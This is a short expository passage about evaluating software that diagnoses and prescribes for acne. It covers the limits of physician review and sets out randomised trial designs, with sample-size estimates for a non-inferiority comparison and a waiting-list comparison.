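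Physicians reviewing decisions can spot a wrong diagnosis or a cream the patient should not use. But they work from what the software recorded, so they may miss a symptom it never asked about. They also cannot tell from a sensible prescription whether the patient used the cream or the acne cleared. Even a follow-up survey would be hard to interpret, because acne comes and goes, and some patients would have improved without treatment.

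Only a comparison group can separate the software's effect from that improvement, and the right group depends on the claim. To show that the software is as good as a doctor, investigators would randomise patients to the software or a doctor. If half the doctors' patients improved, the trial would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a result more than 10 percentage points worse. To show that the software helps people who would otherwise go untreated, investigators could randomise patients to immediate access or a waiting list. If 50% improved with the software and 35% while waiting, about 340 people would be enough, fewer than the 500 whose prescriptions physicians are already reviewing.
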